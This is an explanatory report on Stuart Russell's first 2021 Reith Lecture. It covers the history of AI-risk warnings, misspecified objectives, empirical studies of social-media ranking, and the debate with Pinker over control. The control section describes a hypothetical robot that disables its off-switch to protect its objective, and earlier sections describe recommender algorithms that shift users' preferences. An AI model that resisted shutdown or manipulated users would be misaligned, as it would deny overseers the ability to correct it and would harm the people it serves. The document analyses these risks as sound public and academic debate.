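# Stuart Russell's first Reith Lecture, "The Biggest Event in Human History"

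## Background: Stuart Russell, the BBC series and the earlier warnings

"The Biggest Event in Human History" is a radio lecture about artificial intelligence (AI) by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. BBC Radio 4 broadcast it on 1 December 2021 as the first of four lectures in the series "Living with Artificial Intelligence". Russell argues that machines able to learn any task a human can do would change civilisation more than anything before them. He also argues that such machines would be dangerous if built in the usual way, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the means. He opened by calling the "eventual emergence of general-purpose artificial intelligence" the biggest event in human history (quoted in Manyika, 2022, *Getting AI Right*).

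### Russell and the Reith Lectures

Russell comes from Portsmouth, studied at Oxford and Stanford, and teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995 and in use at more than 1,500 universities by 2023. In 2016 he and other academics founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping advanced AI under human control. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has been calling AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, and for most of that time hardly anyone listened. AI researchers would find his warnings harder to dismiss than a physicist's, because many of them learned the subject from his textbook.

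The BBC started the Reith Lectures in 1948 in honour of John Reith, its first director-general, and has invited a prominent figure to give them almost every year since. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the first. The lectures aim "to advance public understanding and debate", a phrase quoted in McCarty's *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"* (2021). Stuart Russell was the first computer scientist invited to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). Earlier lecturers had covered related subjects. Leon Bagrit spoke on automation in 1964, and the philosopher John Searle spoke on minds and brains in 1984.

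Russell gave his four lectures in four cities. The journalist Anita Anand chaired them, and the BBC recorded them in the autumn before the broadcasts. The first took place in London, at the Alan Turing Institute in the British Library. According to the New Statesman (2021), the other three dealt with weapons, work and how people can keep control over machines. UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) lists 22 December as the broadcast date of the last lecture, given in Newcastle.

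This report quotes the lecture from published accounts of it. The fullest is Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by the science writer Philip Ball, who was in the audience. A few months later, Russell's essay *If We Succeed* (2022), published in the journal *Daedalus*, made much of the same argument in more detail, in places almost word for word. Both list jobs that capable machines might do, from building bridges to cooking dinner for a hundred guests, but only the lecture includes sorting the paper from the plastic.

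### Objectives, general-purpose AI and the control problem

An objective is whatever a machine's makers build it to achieve. It may be a goal, such as checkmate, or a quantity to minimize, such as minutes on the road for a satnav, or to maximize, such as points in a video game. A machine can have an objective without wanting or feeling anything, as a satnav does. Russell stresses in the essay that he is worried about the objectives people give machines, and that his worry does not depend on a machine becoming conscious and inventing purposes of its own.

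General-purpose AI is AI that can, in the lecture's words as Prospect reports them, "quickly learn to perform well" at anything people can do. A chess program that can beat every living person at chess but do nothing else falls far short. The essay's definition is a little more demanding because it also covers tasks that people can only do well in groups, so a system would have to match a construction firm as well as a bricklayer. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. The ambition is as old as the field. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its pioneers, predicted in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

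The control problem is how people can keep power, permanently, over machines more capable than themselves. Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that humans are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves, so they will have to keep power over things more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. Keeping it permanently is the hard part, because a method that works on this year's machines but fails on better ones ten years later only postpones the problem.

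### Warnings from 1951 to 2014

Some of these fears are older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans machines in case they replace humans as masters of the earth. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy humankind. Alan Turing, whom many regard as the founder of computer science, treated the idea as a serious forecast. He told a society in Manchester in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect "the machines to take control".

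Russell quoted this in the lecture. At least two press accounts, including Prospect's, wrongly attribute the "feeble powers" line to Turing's famous paper of the year before, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). That paper is about whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing predicted in it that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In an endnote to the essay, Russell correctly cites the source of the line as a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", now in the Turing Digital Archive.

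Prospect also dates to 1950 Turing's remark that a thinking machine might outdo people at thinking, "and then where should we be?" The remark actually comes from a third text, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. So Turing put the question to BBC listeners seventy years before Russell did. In the talk, he imagined people keeping the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought humans would still feel humbled as a species. He compared the danger to that of losing our position to the pig or the rat, but said the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

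Turing did not really explain why cleverer machines would end up in charge. In the essay, Russell says he believes Turing was thinking of machines that pursue fixed objectives, given to them by people, that turn out to conflict with human benefit. This may be right, but it is a guess, because the lines Russell quotes are about machines overtaking human ability and he adds the part about objectives himself.

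I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, described how machines might overtake humans. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

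People who quote Good often leave out the condition, as Gizmodo pointed out, and so does Prospect's article on the lecture. Omitting it turns his sentence into a promise. The condition introduces the control problem, along with a rather strange solution in which the machine tells humans how to control it. That can only work if the machine is already docile. Good still supported building such a machine, and began the same paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so soon.

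Six years earlier, Good (1959) had come closer to Russell's concern. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Russell wants the same outcome, but Good did not say in that passage how to turn that aim into something a machine could follow, and Russell thinks the whole enterprise could fail at that step.

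The lecture's title comes from an article that Russell wrote with Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. The four used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history." The next sentence, which the lecture's title leaves out, is a warning that this event "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

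The four authors argued that no law of physics stops particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, humanity would not simply reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how it was treating AI. They added that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all".

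Three of the four were physicists, and Prospect later remarked that there was no particular reason to give a similar warning by Hawking much credence, since he was not an expert in AI. That complaint does not apply to Russell, who is an expert in AI. He kept the argument from physics in the essay he wrote alone, asking what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the brain. This is a decent reason to think general-purpose AI is possible, though it does not help predict when such AI might arrive.

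### "Human Compatible"

The 2014 article told readers to worry but hardly explained what would go wrong. Russell's book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, published in October 2019, provides that explanation and is the lecture's most direct forerunner. Russell blames the field's idea of success, which is to get better at achieving rigid goals that humans have specified. Such goals can leave out things people care about, and these omissions matter more as machines become more capable. He expects progress to continue regardless, because human-level AI could be worth many trillions of dollars.

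In the book, Russell also argues that research on making human-level AI safe should begin now. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive or how long the safety research will take, so the AI might arrive before the research is finished. He then proposes three design principles, under which a machine starts out unsure of what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

Russell spent part of the book on colleagues who dismiss the risk. He attributed some of their resistance to tribalism, saying that AI researchers hear talk of danger as an attack on their field. Some critics had other reasons for doubt. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book in *Nature* and was not persuaded that a second intelligent species would ever appear. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about the book in the *New York Times*, also doubted that a brilliant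 machine could lack so much common sense that it would wreck the world over a badly worded goal. Two years later, Russell gave his first Reith Lecture at Leslie's institute.

### AI in late 2021

Russell's audience knew an earlier generation of AI. GPT-3, a very large neural network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in a text, had existed since 2020, but ChatGPT, which made such a model available to the general public, came out only in November 2022. The most famous successes were in games and science. AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, and AlphaFold had made major progress in predicting the shapes of proteins. In the spring of 2022, Manyika wrote that language models could already produce human-like prose and software code, and he listed reasoning and common sense among the hard problems still open.

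In the essay, Russell grants GPT-3 "intriguing abilities" but calls the language understanding of current systems "brittle and often parrot-like", and he considers it too optimistic to think that more data and computing power will be enough. He expects the field to swing back within the coming decade from pure deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) towards systems built on logic and probability, though he admits that many colleagues disagree. He was therefore sincere when he told his listeners, as The Herald reported, that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI". He argued for acting early because the stakes are so large and nobody can predict when a conceptual breakthrough will come.

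## The lecture on intelligence, AI's history and fixed objectives

Russell begins his argument by defining humans as intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". Perceiving, learning, inventing and listening to lectures count as intelligent because they help people to act successfully. Russell said that AI researchers borrowed this definition in the 1950s, when it was widely accepted, and he supported it with Aristotle's remark that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". He then applied the definition to machines by replacing "our" with "their", and he thinks the field went wrong when it made that change.

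### From Aristotle to expected utility

Aristotle's remark leaves out uncertainty, and Russell describes how later thinkers added it. In the seventeenth century, the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of £100 or nothing has an expected value of £50, so by Arnauld's rule a person should prefer it to a certain £45.

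Many people would take the £45. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained this by replacing money with utility, which is what an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. If utility grows as the square root of the money, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10) and the certain £45 has a utility of about 6.7, so taking the £45 is rational.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis. They showed that if a person's preferences obey certain rules of consistency, that person can be described as maximizing expected utility. One of the rules is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The rules don't limit what people may want, so someone who cared only about owning bottle tops could obey all of them. The theory takes ends as given, as Aristotle did, and deals with the means to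 them.

### McCarty's objection and the drill press

McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, raised his complaint on Humanist, an online discussion group he edits. Russell had given no source for the "widely accepted" definition, and McCarty asked whether anyone recognised it. He thought it excluded many kinds of intelligence that people treasure, and pointed out that Aristotle was discussing practical wisdom. His main worry was that the history ran the other way, and that people were now redefining the human using a notion made for machines. Accepting this seemed to him the greatest of the dangers Russell had hinted at.

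In the thread under McCarty's question, another member, Henry Schaffer, asked whether a drill press he had used that week was intelligent. It is a machine, and its action, turning a bit, can be expected to achieve the objective of making a hole in wood. James Rovira objected that machines have only the objectives people build into them. Maurizio Lana recalled the philosopher Luciano Floridi's point that a dishwasher may clean dishes better than a person does without needing any intelligence.

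Russell had already given most of a reply in an interview published as *Defining Intelligence* (2017), where he described intelligence as the ability to act successfully, "to choose actions that are likely to achieve your objectives". A drill press doesn't choose actions; it turns the same way whether wood or a hand is under the bit. The essay does allow thermostats to count as agents, which are things that perceive and act, and a thermostat at least responds to the temperature. On this view a thermostat has a tiny amount of intelligence, which sounds odd but is consistent with a definition that treats intelligence as a matter of degree. Russell accepts Rovira's point and builds on it.

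McCarty's complaint about the source is harder to answer. In the essay, Russell no longer mentions a 1950s definition of human intelligence. He writes that some early researchers tried to emulate human thinking, but that the notion of rationality prevailed. In the 2017 interview he had even said that AI's definition of intelligence, "if there is one", used to be narrower, requiring a program with a logical goal to produce a plan guaranteed to reach it. That is hard to reconcile with the lecture's claim that the definition had been the same from the beginning. But Russell has the better case on the direction of borrowing, since Arnauld and Bernoulli were writing about human choices long before there were computers.

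Russell also said in the interview that AI is "not aiming to copy humans", so his definition is a target for engineers and need not cover everything people admire in a mind. Perfectly maximizing utility is infeasible even in chess, let alone in the world, so he proposed aiming instead for the program that does best on a given machine with limited speed and memory. He calls this bounded optimality.

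### From draughts to deep learning

The lecture's history of AI, as the New Statesman reported it, began with the first successful learning program, Arthur Samuel's draughts player, which was shown on television in 1956 to have learned to beat him. In 1987 a self-driving Mercedes drove on the autobahn. In the decade before the lecture, deep learning systems learned to recognise speech, objects and images, and by 2021 AI was used in everything from search engines to autonomous delivery planes.

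The essay covers the years between. From about 1960, researchers wrote programs that reasoned with logic, and engineers now use descendants of those programs to check chip designs before production. In the 1980s the field took up probability, largely because of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Russell, then a student at Stanford, recalled in the 2017 interview that people there argued that probability could not work in expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules). Pearl's 1988 book convinced him that they were wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, later handled Go, a game with about 10<sup>170</sup> positions.

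These methods have little in common technically, but in nearly all of them a person supplies the objective and the machine looks for a way to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. A route planner has a destination and a number for each stretch of road, such as its travel time, and searches for the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward at each step, r<sub>0</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, …, and has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It learns a way of acting that maximizes the expected value of r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + ….

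Other fields work the same way. Control theorists minimize a quantity, such as a rocket's distance from its planned path, and economists maximize the utility of a person or the welfare of a group. In slides for an earlier talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell noted that all these disciplines treat utility as "exogenously specified", meaning it comes from outside the theory.

This is harmless for people. An economist who models a shopper is describing wants that the shopper already has, and the shopper still has any that the economist leaves out. A machine has no wants of its own, so whatever its makers leave out of the objective is missing. Russell therefore writes in the essay that the standard model, for all its achievements, "is a mistake" that came from transferring a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines. In the slides he illustrated the danger with King Midas, who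 got exactly what he asked for, and with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

### Speed, safety and sheep

The standard model does well in the laboratory because the objective there is usually complete. In chess, for example, the only objective is checkmate. Once machines move into the real world, Russell said in a passage quoted by the columnist John Naughton, "we are unable to specify these objectives completely and correctly". He gave the example of self-driving cars, whose makers have found it extraordinarily difficult to balance speed against legality, comfort, politeness, and the safety of passengers and sheep.

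Leaving something out of a machine's objective can make the result worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are 10 units of effort to divide between a car's speed and its safety, and the true value of the result is the square root of the speed units plus the square root of the safety units. An even split gives the best possible value, √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If the objective mentions only speed, the machine puts all 10 units into speed, and the true value falls to √10, or about 3.16.

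Most of the damage comes from the last unit. Moving from five units of speed to nine lowers the true value by only 0.47, to 4.00, while moving from nine to ten lowers it by a further 0.84. A weak optimizer that stopped at six or seven units would look almost perfect, and its makers might well conclude that the objective was fine. If the car had started out too slow, with two units of speed and eight of safety, the first increases in speed would even have raised the true value.

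Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then both at Russell's Berkeley centre, proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximizes an objective that covers only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because a machine whose objective covers speed but not safety, for example, could still trade any remaining safety for a little more speed, so it would not have finished.

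They note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state need not be a bad one. Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses grow without limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The car example fails the last condition because safety cannot go below zero, so the loss stops at 1.31.

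Both theorems assume that the objective never changes and that the machine pursues it to the limit. Companies regularly rewrite their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revision can work, provided that the machine wastes nothing, each new objective covers what people care about most at that moment, and the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. People must also remain able to change the objective, and Russell doubts they could with a very capable machine. For today's software, regular revision is a fairly good answer to the car example.

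### What the lecture claimed about social media

Russell's main example of harm that had already happened was the software that chooses posts for social media users. The New Statesman quoted him as saying that such algorithms are not "particularly intelligent" but hold "more power over people's cognitive intake" than any dictator ever had. Their designers expected them to win clicks by showing people more of what they already liked. Russell said the algorithms instead learned to change the user's mind, "by making the user more predictable", and that users with more extreme preferences seemed more predictable.

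The mechanism is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. The system shows a post, records whether the user clicks, and adjusts itself to earn more clicks. If it counts only the next click, it can do no better than guess the user's present tastes. If it counts clicks over several months, it can also gain, without anyone intending it, from posts that change those tastes, because a user who reliably clicks on one kind of post brings in more clicks than one who is hard to predict.

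The incentive exists in theory, but the lecture presented the result as something that had happened. A paper Russell co-authored a few months later was more cautious. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) says that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Its evidence came from simulated users. A system trained on long-term engagement drove all their preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. On the paper's measure of unwanted change, the long-term system scored 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one.

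*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains why the effect is hard to measure in real people. When a system gets better at predicting someone's clicks, it may have learned about the person, or the person may have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, and users stayed more engaged after it ended. The evidence pointed largely to the recommender, which had learned from what people did during the campaign and rearranged their feeds.

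### Whether ranking amplifies divisive posts

On Twitter, at least, there is good evidence that it did. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread, and 0.2 is usually considered small.)

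When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like them, the same users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. This finding supports Russell's general argument better than his claim about changed minds does. Engagement is a misspecified objective here, one that leaves out or misstates something people care about, and it can do harm even if nobody's tastes change. Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes, hostility fell, but almost entirely because there was less hostility toward the reader's own side.

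*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a far larger experiment in India, on a video platform similar to TikTok. Randomly chosen posts replaced the personalized feed of 2 million users, while 6 million kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, views of "toxic" posts, meaning ones that attacked or threatened the Muslim minority, fell by 27 per cent on average. But people who had previously seen the fewest such posts now saw more, about 13 in the month compared with 10. The algorithm had therefore been showing more of these posts to people with a record of watching them, and fewer to others. Time on the platform fell by 35 per cent, so the company had a strong reason to keep the algorithm.

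### Whether ranking changes what people want

Kalra's results count somewhat against the lecture on this question. Users with random feeds shared fewer toxic posts, but they were 18 per cent more likely to share the toxic posts they saw, and the users keenest on toxic posts went looking for them. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points. Kalra concludes that people's behaviour on the platform comes mainly from tastes they already had.

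That argument has a gap, because these people had been using the algorithm before the experiment. It may already have shaped their tastes, and a month without it would not necessarily undo that. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect.

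This is probably because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they then kept following. Among users newly switched to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. This is the best evidence that a feed can change its users in a lasting way. It weakens earlier findings of no effect, including those from Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which came from switching algorithms off. But Gauthier and colleagues found no change in party allegiance or in hostility between parties, and a move to the right is not the same as a move to the extremes.

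Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking themselves in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited 1,256 X users for ten days and used a browser extension to move posts full of partisan hostility up or down their feeds. On a 100-degree scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, so the link between maximising clicks and spreading hostility may be weaker than the lecture suggests.

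The longest test came from Russell's centre. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, reliable news or views that cut across party stereotypes. Taken together, they lowered an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The narrowing is small, though it equals about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy or support for political violence.

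Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking was not the best one for keeping these people on the site. Russell's account depends on an algorithm that is good enough at getting clicks to learn that changing people brings more clicks. This result makes that look less likely, at least for X.

The closest match to his claim about extremes comes from *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), which reports a mathematical model and controlled experiments. Personalizing a ranking and rewarding engagement together increased both polarization and the reading of ideologically extreme material. But what people read under a given ranking is not the same as what they want. None of the experiments described here measured whether users became more predictable. A direct test would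 check whether a prediction program guesses people's clicks better after they have spent months using the algorithm than before. The program would have to stay fixed, or its own learning would spoil the comparison.

Current evidence suggests that ranking posts for engagement can amplify divisive ones, and that feeds can shift some opinions and feelings, mostly by small amounts. Russell stated as fact that algorithms learned to make people more predictable, but this is still a hypothesis, though a plausible one.

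### Corporations as profit-maximizers

A company with a badly chosen objective may be dangerous for the same reason as a machine with one. According to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary on a socialist website, Russell mentioned that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms". He thought it silly to blame corporations, since "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and said that people should change the rules.

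Naughton went further in his column on the lecture. He argued that we already live among superintelligent machines, because corporations are superintelligent. Their staff collectively know more than any individual, and they are immensely rich, outlive people, and pursue shareholder value whatever the damage. His example was Facebook, where Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote in a 2016 memo that the company connects people and added, "That's why all the work we do in growth is justified." The passage Naughton quotes does not mention shareholders. If anything, it suggests that a company can pursue a stand-in for profit as single-mindedly as profit itself.

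The comparison has some scholarly support. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats the designer of an AI system as facing the same difficulty as someone drafting a contract, who can never write down everything the parties intend. But a machine in the standard model has only the objective its makers gave it, while a company is made up of people. An employee told to raise profits usually understands that this does not include poisoning customers, and may refuse, resign or call a journalist if a manager suggests otherwise.

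## The lecture on general-purpose AI and the problem of control

Russell calls the standard model a mistake, but he does not ask anyone to stop working on general-purpose AI. He said in the lecture that such AI could sustainably "raise the living standard of everyone on Earth" to a respectable level, according to *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*. He thinks a benefit that large makes the work more or less unstoppable.

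### What the prize is worth

In the essay, Russell estimates that bringing everyone on Earth up to a "respectable" level would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He takes "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

Economists turn a yearly income into a single sum by dividing it by a discount rate. At 5 per cent, $100 a year for ever is worth $2,000 today, because $2,000 in the bank at 5 per cent pays $100 a year. At the same rate, $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion.

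Russell's calculation assumes that the whole gain arrives at once and lasts for ever. If the technology comes in gradually over ten years, his figure falls to $9.4 quadrillion, and over twenty years to $6.8 quadrillion. A discount rate of 10 per cent would halve the original figure. The calculation also compares the AI future with a world economy that stays at $76 trillion, though the economy would presumably have grown anyway. But Russell's argument only requires the figure to be far larger than current spending on AI research, and it would be on any of these assumptions.

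The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and needed railways, electricity, computers and much else. Russell's estimate requires no revolutionary inventions apart from general-purpose AI itself. He expects the machines to apply existing human knowledge more effectively and on a larger scale.

He cautions that companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology, and that economic incentives may slow its spread. He also says that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials could become relatively more expensive. Land looks like a real difficulty for the estimate, because a respectable life includes a home, and robots that can build houses cheaply can't create more land in central London.

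### Why one machine should do everything

Philip Ball accepted in Prospect that people might want machines to build bridges, cook dinner and teach children to read, but asked "why all in one general-purpose machine?" He cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people need AI tools, not artificial humans.

In the essay, Russell answers that the savings come from generality. Building a bridge today takes many kinds of specialists, organised into contractors and subcontractors. With general-purpose AI, every robot would have access to all human knowledge and skills. Robots would differ only in their bodies, for example with legs for construction or wheels for moving goods.

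This explains why a general system would be worth more than a narrow one, but the $750 trillion may not require complete generality. A large collection of narrow tools might deliver much of it, although making them work together would take fairly general abilities.

### A long way off, and why that is no comfort

Russell told his audience that general-purpose AI was still a long way off and that it makes no sense to talk about a machine's IQ. The Herald reported his remark that Google can't find its way out of a paper bag. The essay explains the point about IQ with the example of a search engine, which has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program, which is the reverse. There will therefore be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. By the time a system is good at everything, it will almost certainly be far ahead of people at many things, because computers have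 so much more speed and memory.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had used the same fact to dismiss the worry, arguing that "smarter than humans" means nothing if intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but that this does little to protect them from us.

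Russell then told the London audience about a failed prediction in nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, someone asked Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in the next thirty years. Rutherford said that anyone who looked for power in atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning, the physicist Leo Szilard read this in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell said the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours".

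"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress, because he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Fission in uranium was discovered only in 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. The story does show that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but it is one case, chosen because the expert was wrong. Experts are also sometimes right to call something impossible, as physicists were about perpetual motion machines.

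Nine years would still be too little time if the safety work takes longer. Russell wrote in 2019 that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing.

His own forecast was cautious. In a recorded conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), he was reasonably confident that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century, and said most experts expected it around the middle. The essay quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who said in 1977 that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

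### The control argument

Russell's argument for danger, as it appears in the essay and in published quotations from the lecture, can be set out in five steps:

1. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species.
2. People will build machines more capable than themselves.
3. The objectives people give those machines will leave out or misstate something people care about.
4. A capable machine will protect its objective, even against people who try to switch it off.
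5. People will therefore come into conflict with the machine and lose.

In the lecture, Russell said that putting the wrong objective into a super-intelligent machine would create "a conflict that we are bound to lose", as Prospect reported.

The least obvious step is that a machine would protect its objective. Russell explained it with a coffee-fetching robot in *Scientific American*'s "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" (2016). Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on its way to the kitchen. Its chance of fetching the coffee is 90 per cent if it leaves the switch alone and 100 per cent if it disables the switch first. A machine built to choose whatever is most likely to succeed will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

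None of this requires a machine to be conscious. A chess program can defend its king and beat a human opponent without caring about the king. In the 2016 article, Russell called the idea of a spontaneously evil machine mind "just silly".

### Pinker's objection

Pinker thinks such scenarios are self-refuting. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he wrote that they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. He argued that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, and that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "kill the light" by pulling out a pistol and shooting it. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), Mitchell similarly blamed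 such fears on flawed intuitions about intelligence.

When the two men talked in 2020, Pinker added that engineers never build anything with a single goal. A car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, he said, and a "super-optimizer" that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

Russell called the number of goals a red herring, because several goals, once weighed against each other, amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will still leave out things people care about. A list of a thousand things people value would probably not mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

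Russell also doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an arithmetic bug. (He remembered it as a multiplication bug, but it was in division.) Testing a very capable machine would be far harder, because the testers would have to anticipate everything it might do in the world.

Russell's best reply to the charge of misunderstanding is in the 2019 article, his answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He argues that a machine may know its plan causes problems for people, but if its objective gives those problems no weight, the knowledge makes no difference to what it does. Pinker's position is awkward here because he separates intelligence from goals when he dismisses the idea that clever robots would want to dominate people, but then counts respect for people's intentions as part of being intelligent.

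Pinker's objection is stronger against a machine whose objective is to do what its user means, because such a machine would behave better as it understood people better. But somebody has to give it that objective correctly, and doing so is close to what Russell proposes.

Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximizing clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the incorrect objective. By Russell's account, Facebook had made the mistake LeCun dismissed, but it had also noticed the mistake and stopped, as Pinker expects engineers to do.

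### Which steps the two sides dispute

Pinker disputes most of the argument. He doubts that intelligence is a single power that a machine could have more of. He also doubts that machines could get far enough ahead to defeat every human attempt at control, because learning about the world requires experiments, which take time. He thinks competent engineers would catch a disastrous objective before deployment. He denies that machines would necessarily protect themselves, citing his phone, which does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and the bee, which dies when it stings.

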